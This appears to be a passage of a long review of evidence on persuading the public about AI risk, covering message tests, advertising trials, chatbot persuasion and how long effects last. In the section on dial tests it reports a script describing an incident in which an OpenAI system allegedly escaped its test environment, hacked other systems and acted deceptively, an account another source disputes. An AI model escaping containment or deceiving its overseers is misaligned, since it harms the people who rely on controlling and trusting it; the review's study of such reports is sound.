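Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people less worried about bias. They don't show what happens to newspapers, parliaments or research budgets. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, but an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the question of institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make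 documented harms less visible.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which leaves open that the two sometimes compete. Researchers could test for this competition in the news media and legislatures by tracking whether articles about AI bias become rarer after extinction warnings dominate the news, or whether lawmakers who attend a briefing on extinction ask fewer questions about deepfakes.

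Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of videos. The experiments can't show whether someone who subscribes to several channels about extinction gradually loses interest in everything else about AI, or becomes interested in AI policy generally and starts following the debate on bias too.

### Policy support and action

A message can change support for a policy without changing what people do themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment on a more ordinary risk, that AI tools may weaken children's mathematical reasoning. Of 993 respondents, 482 received information about this risk and 511 did not. Both groups initially thought AI was good for mathematical reasoning. Afterwards, the informed group thought, on average, that unrestricted use would damage it in the long run, and the gap between the groups was 0.43 standard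 deviations.

The informed respondents wanted AI tools about as much as before but became more supportive of collective restrictions. A parent may think a tool is harmful and still not want their child to be the only one without it. People can't avoid an AI catastrophe by changing only their own behaviour either, so a campaigner who measured only personal behaviour could wrongly conclude that a message had failed.

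Readers of Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, and Roniger did not check whether people followed through.

Social Change Lab went further by offering people a real petition. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to compare eight conditions and measure actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The resulting trial, in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all.

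More than a quarter of participants signed the petition for AI regulation, but this figure covers all the harms together, so it doesn't show how many more signatures one message produced than another. The index combines measures of willingness to act, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction was one seventh as effective at getting signatures. The result is still discouraging for campaigners who expect the most serious danger to prompt the most action.

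The harm that frightens people most may also differ from the one that gets them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that research by Social Change Lab, apparently from the same project, found that autonomous weapons were the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

### Comparing the effects

The table shows the main results on beliefs and concern as percentages of each scale's range. For example, a scale from 1 to 10 has a range of 9 points, so a rise of 0.5 points is about 6%.

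| Experiment | Outcome | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, long essays | Concern, 1–10 | +0.5 | 6% |
| AI Impacts, short arguments | Probability of catastrophe, 0–100% | +1.3 | 1% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | AI's capability of existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Same question, 1–5 | +0.25 | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Same question, 1–10 | +0.31 | 3% |
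| Travis M., long descriptions against short | Concern, 0–4 | +0.14, not significant | 4% |

Beliefs and concern moved a little in the direction campaigners want. Five headlines had about as much effect as a long essay, but this is weak evidence that length hardly matters, because Alexander's readers already knew the arguments and the two studies asked different questions. His figure and AI Impacts' are also before-and-after changes, while Hoes and Gilardi compared people who saw headlines with people who saw none.

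The two rows for Study 3 are a reason not to read much into the ranking. The headlines and the study were the same, yet the effect was almost twice as large on the five-point scale as on the ten-point one, and only the five-point result remained significant after the adjustment. A campaigner comparing two videos should use the same question and answer scale for both. Otherwise, one video may appear more effective only because its question had fewer answer options.

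## Message tests of extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners often choose what to say by running a message test, in which people compare or react to several messages. Two recent tests suggest that a campaign about AI should open with jobs, children or other present-day problems and raise catastrophe later. But neither test compared people who had seen a message with people who hadn't, so the tests are better evidence of what people find compelling than of what changes their minds.

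### What the tests record

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in November 2025 with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. Their test used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents see a few messages at a time and choose the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is:

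score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message appears 3,500 times, and people choose it as best 1,400 times and as worst 350 times. Its score is (1,400 − 350) ÷ 3,500 = 0.3. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero.

Forcing people to choose stops them from giving every message a high rating, but the scores are only relative. If four messages would persuade 10%, 9%, 8% and 7% of viewers, respondents who judged them perfectly would always choose the last one as worst, and it would get the lowest possible score despite persuading 7% of its viewers.

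A dial test records reactions moment by moment. *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, by the American message-testing firm Engagious, describes the firm's procedure. Each participant turns a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with or like what they are hearing. Software reads every dial once a second, and a moderator writes down the group's average at the end of each sentence, then asks people about the high and low points. Engagious moved its dial tests online in 2020, so one group can now include people from different regions.

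Dial tests don't rely on people remembering how they felt (Lawson et al., 2020, *Do touch that dial*). They can show an editor exactly which line made ratings fall. But a line that scores 75 may have won over sceptics or pleased people who already agreed with it.

Polls that ask people whether they agree with a quotation have the same limitation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 38% of American voters agreed with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that AI would bring enormous gains through scientific progress, and 18% disagreed. This was the most popular positive statement in the poll. Campaigners can use the result to see which claims already fit voters' views, but a claim that few people accept today might still change the most minds.

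### Why extinction may be hard to take in

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction might fail.

People avoid thinking about their own death, which is one reason a message about extinction might fail to persuade them. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever raised the subject. People might therefore notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it.

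People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every four months, they would grow 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. Someone who expected every four-month gain to equal the first would predict only a 10-fold improvement after three years, so a forecast like *AI 2027* would seem absurd to them.

The third reason is that people remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives (the self-reference effect). Any parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear war, which the 1983 television film *The Day After* made vivid for a mass audience. Its viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

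The self-reference explanation seems the most convincing. The paper's main example of a story that engaged the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, which led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. That story is also about death, so reluctance to think about death can't explain why people paid attention to it and not to extinction. Frightening messages about cancer, which also bring death to mind, had some of the largest effects in Bigsby and Albarracín's review.

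The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect messages about AI. It relies partly on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk in May 2023, but they remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news of Raine's death. The later rise is suggestive, but it is only one episode, and people may search for a subject without wanting to act on it.

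### Eighteen messages, six themes

For the MaxDiff test, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, all of similar length. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and chose between them based on how likely each was to prompt action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

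In total, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error should be fairly small.

| Theme | Result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
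| Inequality | More often chosen as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as worst | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, though it still came only fourth |

The existential risk message came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among the youngest adults, although the abstract says it did worst "across all demographics". Fourth is still a poor result, but campaigners who make TikTok videos for young people have less reason to worry about using the message than those who advertise to retirees.

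Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a subject. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been zero instead of negative. The researchers concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but one unusually good or bad message can still change a theme's score.

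Participants in the paper's focus groups cared a great deal about losing work, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This makes the result for jobs harder to interpret, because they might choose a message about jobs as the one most likely to make them act, but act by updating their CV rather than writing to Congress.

The researchers also tried to identify who would be easiest to mobilise. The Seismic Foundation had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and a statistical model sorted them into 20 groups. Two groups looked especially promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI enthusiastically but fear for their jobs, while "World Guardians" are older and more affluent and worry more about society than about themselves. Both take part in politics more than average. Some World Guardians already see AI as adding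 to other existential risks, so they might respond well to a message about extinction that bored most other people.

### From executives' warnings to Hugging Face

Engagious ran dial tests on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

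For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a story about that July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The script described how an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to groups on both sides, and Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

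The argument that worked followed this order:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face attack.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, then AI itself becoming a threat.
4. **Government action:** the Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch". The script also called for tighter controls on chip exports, a right for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

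Engagious had expected to need current problems first, to earn credibility before mentioning catastrophe, but had not expected to need a real example. It doesn't report testing a script that opened with extinction or with the attack, so the evidence for including the Hugging Face example is stronger than the evidence for this order.

The second script also differed from the first by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. Engagious thought this gave them a familiar reference point, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* warns that such films make AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the better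 reception.

These were small groups with no controls, and Engagious' summary doesn't give the number of participants or any dial scores. It doesn't name the client either, but the client probably favoured regulation, since the firm spent the second round improving the case for it. Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants found it weak. They doubted its promises about health, food and the economy and didn't believe that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor". An AI company's advertising agency might have written a much better script.

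Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published on 30 September 2026, disputes the Hugging Face story. It calls the incident a chain of poor human decisions and denies that a rogue AI escaped. A viewer worried by the script might become less worried after reading it. The two explanations overlap, since people can make careless decisions about a system that then does something they didn't intend. But a viewer who blames only the people will probably want better management at OpenAI and see no reason to fear more capable systems.

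The attack also makes the MaxDiff result less current, because in October 2025 a campaigner warning about loss of control had no incident like this to describe. Existential risk might still rank last in a new test that included such an incident, but the gap could be smaller.

### Does the highest-rated message persuade most?

Researchers distinguish a message's perceived effectiveness, which is how persuasive people say it is, from its actual effectiveness, which is how much it changes their views or behaviour. MaxDiff and dial tests measure perceived effectiveness, so they can help a campaigner choose between messages only to the extent that it tracks actual effectiveness.

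The best evidence in favour of ratings is a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. It pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. The paper concludes that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. However, a correlation of 0.41 means that ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

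*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such correlations can't show whether ratings rank messages correctly. The invented figures below illustrate the problem. In them, half of each message's readers like it.

| Readers | Rating, 0–10 | Rise in support for licensing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs message, unimpressed | 5 | 0 points |
| Jobs message, impressed | 9 | 6 points |
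| Extinction message, unimpressed | 3 | 2 points |
| Extinction message, impressed | 7 | 8 points |

For both messages, people who rate the message higher also change their views more. Across all four groups, the correlation is 0.71, much stronger than in the meta-analysis. Yet the jobs message is rated higher on average (7 versus 5), while the extinction message raises support more (5 points versus 3). A campaigner who chose the higher-rated message would raise support by two fifths less.

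Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found that political professionals and ordinary people both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade, across 172 written political messages. Kalla said that professionals who write such messages have "fairly poor intuitions" about what persuades (AlphaGalileo, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*). The finding doesn't fully apply to MaxDiff, which asks people what would move them rather than how others will react. But people may not be much better at predicting their own reactions.

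The AI Impacts polls give another reason for caution about ratings, since participants rated the control text about music third. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that people's ratings of political content may not match its persuasiveness, and concludes that researchers should measure attitudes directly. In that study, 1,601 Americans gave their views on a policy before and after reading a message of about 100 words. Support rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, but there was no comparison group that read nothing.

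The MaxDiff researchers could have tested the messages directly by randomly assigning their 1,063 respondents to one of the six themes or a control message, with about 150 people in each group. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 per group to detect a 3-point difference reliably. If answers about AI vary about as much as answers about the policies in that study, groups of 150 could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points. That would be enough to find a large advantage for jobs over extinction, but probably not to distinguish jobs from children. MaxDiff gives a finer ranking because everyone judges many messages, but it may rank them on the wrong measure.

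Job losses also did better than extinction in Social Change Lab's randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than a MaxDiff score. But environmental harm, which the MaxDiff researchers didn't include, did better than both. So it is reasonable to think that jobs are a better opening than extinction for getting people to act, but much less clear that they are the best one.

### Lead with jobs or say extinction first

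Campaigners who want to start with immediate harms argue that politicians will do little about AI until voters care more about it, and that warnings about extinction will persuade few voters to care. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares AI with the environment, where worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually merged into one political cause. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could similarly lead to safety tests, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same laws and institutions to deal with catastrophic risks.

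ControlAI and MIRI warn plainly about extinction. MIRI (2024) wrote that it wanted to shatter rather than shift the Overton window, the range of ideas people treat as politically acceptable. One argument for this approach is that people worried about jobs will ask for policies about jobs. A government could retrain every redundant worker and still leave companies free to build systems that nobody can control.

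How serious this objection is depends on the policy:

| Policy | Worry that could lead to it | Would it reduce the risk of losing control? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and income support | Jobs | No, because companies could build the same systems |
| Age limits on chatbots | Children | No |
| Safety tests before release | Children | Only if they look for dangerous abilities, and not for systems that companies use internally |
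| Protection for whistleblowers | Any of them | Yes, because staff could also report catastrophic risks |
| Ban on superintelligence | Mainly extinction | Yes, if governments could enforce it |

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that a campaign about everyday harms could lead to age limits or parental controls and go no further. It says campaigners must deliberately connect each harm to broader rules. This is harder for jobs than for children, since testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is at least a form of safety testing. Jobs may therefore be a less useful theme than children, even though jobs scored highest and children second.

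A campaigner could reasonably choose a message that wins fewer supporters if their demands are more relevant. Suppose a video about jobs leads to 1,000 letters and a video about extinction leads to 200, of which 80%, or 160, ask for measures against loss of control. The jobs video would produce more of these requests only if more than 16% of its letters asked for such measures. No one has published this comparison.

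The two approaches are supported by different kinds of evidence. The evidence for focusing on nearby harms comes from the MaxDiff scores, the search data and Social Change Lab's trial, all of which concern attention or willingness to act. The evidence for plain speech includes experiments in which warnings about extinction raised perceived risk. ControlAI also got nearly half of the uncommitted politicians it briefed to sign its statement, but persuading a politician in a private meeting is very different from persuading someone who is scrolling through videos. Wilson reported that 52% of people who read his three-minute explainer on superintelligence became at least moderately more concerned, but that was only 13 of 25 people.

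*From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites surveys in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. That is similar to the shares concerned about relationships (60%) and jobs (57%) in the Seismic Foundation's own survey. But when the foundation's focus groups talked about losing control, some participants meant that rich people and technology companies would have too much power. The similar figures therefore may not mean that extinction is as promising a subject as relationships or jobs. A campaigner who takes the 60% as agreement about rogue AI will probably overestimate how much of the argument people already accept.

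Campaigners may not need to persuade anyone about extinction to win support for moderate regulation. Engagious found that participants in its first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports similar support in a larger poll by an advocacy group. Voters in both parties chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative, including no regulation.

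They also preferred those standards to a ban, which is a problem for groups that want to stop superintelligence. People may need to see a greater danger before they accept a more drastic remedy. That would fit Roniger's finding that fear had the largest effect on support for a pause, but not on support for a regulator.

MIRI's smaller request is for governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" so that they could shut down AI development if they ever decided to. Engagious' participants already supported requiring companies to have a kill switch for a crisis, even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. But someone may back a kill switch because they worry about hackers or data centres and still oppose using it to stop a profitable AI system that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

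## Randomised trials of video and advertising on other issues

Researchers have tested political advertising far more thoroughly than messages about AI risk, often with real videos and thousands of participants. A single advertisement hardly changes anyone's choice of president, but a similar one can raise support for a narrow policy by more than ten percentage points. The effect of an AI risk video depends on which of these cases it resembles, and on how much of the effect measured in a survey also occurs outside one.

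### One more advertisement

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) reports 59 experiments on 49 real advertisements, conducted with 34,000 people in total during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement.

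The average advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about 1% of the range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. Coppock and his colleagues also looked for large effects on some people or from some advertisements, but found little sign of them among Democrats or Republicans, in battleground states, or from advertisements that attacked or praised a candidate.

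Single experiments often produced larger estimates. One advertisement seemed to backfire by almost half a point on the five-point scale, and another seemed to succeed by 0.43 points, a figure corrected in the later *Errata*. Such extremes are about what chance would produce in samples of this size. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one success and three failures. Chance could also mislead a creator who tests one video on 1,000 people.

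These experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands. Someone watching their first video about AI risk has much more left to learn about the subject than the viewers in these experiments had about theirs.

### What campaigns found in their own tests

In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to test their videos before broadcasting them. Swayable randomly assigned people to watch either a campaign video or a public service announcement (on smoking, for example), and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Its archive of 146 experiments covers 617 advertisements, including the unsuccessful ones.

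| Races | Average effect on voting intention | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, the same kinds of office | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The presidential figure is close to the 0.7-point effect from 2016. Advertisements had larger effects in races where voters knew less about the candidates, but voters' knowledge can't fully explain the differences, because the effect in the lower races halved between 2018 and 2020.

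The last column shows how much advertisements differ in persuasiveness once chance is removed. The standard deviation is about half the average effect, so one advertisement is often 50% more persuasive than another. Research assistants rated each video's tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, but none of these reliably predicted which videos worked, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't help in 2020.

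This is a reason to distrust general rules for AI videos, including the advice to open with jobs or children, and to test different versions. If effects follow a bell curve with the same relative spread, the best of five versions would have an effect about 58% larger than average. Tests are noisy and may not identify the best version, so the actual gain would be smaller.

### Why an unfamiliar issue may move more

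Swayable asked people immediately after they watched how they would vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, examined whether campaigns still had an effect on election day. They pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best guess for those was also zero.

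Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman explain the difference by what voters already have to go on:

- **A party label.** In a general election, most voters can choose by party, and little that a campaign tells them is important enough to make them switch.
- **Information from elsewhere.** By election day, voters have heard most of the arguments in the news and kept the ones they care about.
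- **Competing arguments.** A campaign can make one consideration more prominent, but its opponents are doing the same with others.

AI risk currently looks more like a ballot measure, because many people have heard few of the arguments and supporters of both parties favour some regulation. Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts that the same videos would become less persuasive if the parties took clear opposing positions.

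Experiments on specific policies have found much larger effects than experiments on candidates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds supporting lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Their support for the policy was 13.5 points higher than that of people who watched something unrelated. The three-minute video of a teacher that Chen and colleagues had tested on the same policy raised support by about as much, so the extra length may have added little.

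Other policy messages have smaller effects. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points across two experiments with 3,681 people in total.

| Message | Outcome | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| One presidential advertisement, 2016 | Voting intention | 0.7 points, not significant |
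| AI-written arguments on immigration or schools | Attitude to the policy | 2.5 to 4 points |
| Short advertisement against a $15 minimum wage | Share opposing the increase | 9.7 points |
| Short advertisement for lower tuition | Share supporting it | 13.5 points |

The minimum wage is a familiar subject, so unfamiliarity can't explain every large effect. Part of the difference arises because the tuition and minimum wage figures count anyone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" as a new supporter. Many people have no firm view on licensing AI systems, so a video could produce a large rise by this measure while changing each viewer's opinion only slightly.

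The measured effects also depend on who takes part. When Chen, Kalla and Le adjusted the 9.7-point result to match the participants in their later study, it fell to 5.9 points for the same advertisement, even though the two samples differed only modestly. An effect measured in paid survey participants could therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a YouTube channel's audience.

### Video against text

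*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent large studies that found video only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. This makes it less likely that format alone explains why the Existential Risk Observatory's videos did better than its articles.

In the tuition experiment, a written conversation with a chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. The two messages differed in many ways besides format, but a message can clearly change people's minds without a face or a voice.

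The stronger argument for video is that someone who would never read a 5,000-word article on alignment may watch a documentary for half an hour. Survey experiments don't measure this difference in reach because they give everyone the message.

### Tailoring and conversation

Many campaigners believe that a message works better when they adapt it to the person receiving it. Argyle and colleagues tested this by comparing four approaches:

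1. a single general message
2. a single message that GPT-4 adapted to the person's traits and beliefs
3. a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for its position
4. a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected each approach to do better than the one before it. All four changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points, so any advantage over it was probably smaller than that.

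This result does not fit well with the elaboration likelihood model, since a conversation should have made people think harder about the arguments. The conversation may still have made the change in attitudes last longer, but the results cover only attitudes measured in the same survey.

Argyle and colleagues mention work by Tappin and colleagues that found larger benefits from tailoring. Tappin's team tested messages first, then used machine learning to choose those that were more persuasive for particular groups. They had evidence about who responds to which messages, whereas GPT-4 had to infer this from a person's answers.

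Working America, a canvassing organisation that Kalla and Broockman advised without pay, ran experiments early in the election cycle to find voters who changed their minds, then concentrated on similar people. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The method worked only in some elections, and few campaigns have the money and expertise it requires.

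One good general video is therefore a sensible starting point for an AI risk group. Separate versions for nurses, parents and engineers would cost more and might add nothing, unless a test showed that these groups responded to different arguments.

### What a persuaded person costs

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer people's objections, but they first have to be persuaded to talk to it. Chen and colleagues compared how well chatbots and campaign videos persuade people, and how hard it is to get people to engage with each.

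With older models, chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive once people were paying attention. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as a chatbot across immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Newer chatbots have since been more persuasive than video. Chen, Kalla and Le found that they raised support for lower tuition by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average was 13.6 points, but a technical fault had left the video blank, so the comparison uses the video's adjusted effect of 5.9 points from the earlier experiment.

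To estimate costs, Chen and colleagues had to guess how much of a survey effect would remain in ordinary life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was 14% of the survey effect, but individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer. Their estimate of $100 for each person persuaded comes from three steps:

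1. Support for lower tuition was still about 5 points higher a month after people watched the teacher's video.
2. In ordinary life, 1% of that would be 0.05 points, or one person in every 2,000.
3. Showing an advertisement 1,000 times costs about $50 near an election, or 5 cents each time. 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

The researchers also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation had the full 5-point effect, the cost would be $74 per person persuaded. Recruiting people through Prolific would cost about $48 per person persuaded, but Prolific had only around 110,000 active US users.

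Chatbots look cheaper in these figures mainly because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect by 99% but did not reduce the chatbot's, a difference they acknowledge. With the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may well pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end, but it is hard to believe that none of the chatbot's effect would disappear outside a survey.

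### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, the persuaders argued about UK policies, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the topics and prepared in advance.

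| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The kinds of persuader that made more factual claims also changed more minds.

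Video shares some of AI conversation's capacity to present a lot of information. A typical conversation contained six AI replies, or about 1,760 words, which a narrator speaking 150 words a minute could read in about 12 minutes. But packing a script with facts isn't proven to make it more persuasive. When Chen, Kalla and Le told chatbots to concentrate on information, the instruction made no clear difference overall and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

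False claims also seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). A video's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence that its claims are true.

The fourth experiment measured real behaviour, though the sums were small. After the conversation, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

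### How long the effects last

The effects of candidate advertising seem to fade quickly. Coppock and colleagues cite a field experiment by Gerber and colleagues on television advertising as part of the evidence for this. Kalla and Broockman found that when campaigns persuaded voters many months before a general election, the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

The effects of arguments about issues may last longer. According to Argyle and colleagues, earlier research found that political information has small but durable effects, provided it doesn't come with a strong signal of the speaker's group. Most AI risk videos fit that description better than party advertisements do.

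The follow-up surveys on specific policies show substantial fading, though not always to zero:

| Message | Delay | At first | Later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's video, average on a five-point scale | 5 weeks | 0.35 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Teacher's video, share supporting lower tuition | 5 weeks | About 13 points | About 5 points | 38% |
| Conversation with an AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
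| Conversation with a human | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5% |

The first two rows come from the same video and participants. More of the effect seems to last on the average scale than in the share of supporters, perhaps because some people moved just far enough to count as supporters and then slipped back. The scale also averages three questions, only one of which is about in-state tuition. Campaigners who report how much of an effect lasts should say which measure they used.

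Effects also seem to fade more slowly over time. The teacher's video lost 44% of its effect on the scale in five weeks. At that rate, less than 1% of an effect would remain after ten months, but the AI conversations kept 14%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 26%. Comparing different studies is risky, but the comparison fits the idea that people soon forget most of a message and keep a small part for much longer.

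The AI result also suggests that demand effects don't explain all of the original change, since people are unlikely to give an answer just to please a researcher ten months after a conversation. But nobody in these studies watched a second video or talked to the same persuader every week, so the studies don't measure the effect of repeated exposure, which a subscriber to a YouTube channel might get.

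Whether an effect lasts matters much less for one-off actions. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations, but the charity still had the money from the first ones. A letter to a lawmaker also counts even if the sender has lost interest a week later, which is a good reason to ask viewers to write while they are still watching.

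### A worked estimate for one AI risk video

AI in Context's first documentary had 8.9 million views and cost about $160,000. These studies can be used to estimate roughly how many additional people would support licensing the most powerful AI systems three months after seeing a video that popular. The view count is the only recorded figure in this estimate.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
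| Views (recorded) | 8.9 million | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| Different people per view (assumption) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rise in support in a survey experiment (assumption) | 1 point | 4 points | 13 points |
| Share of that effect in ordinary viewing (assumption) | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Share left after three months (assumption) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Additional supporters at first** | **About 450** | **About 35,000** | **About 625,000** |
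| **Additional supporters after three months** | **About 45** | **About 8,700** | **About 312,000** |

The middle estimate works as follows:

1. 8.9 million views × 0.7 = 6.23 million people.
2. 4 points × 14% = 0.56 points, so about 35,000 of them become supporters.
3. 35,000 × 25% = about 8,700 supporters after three months.

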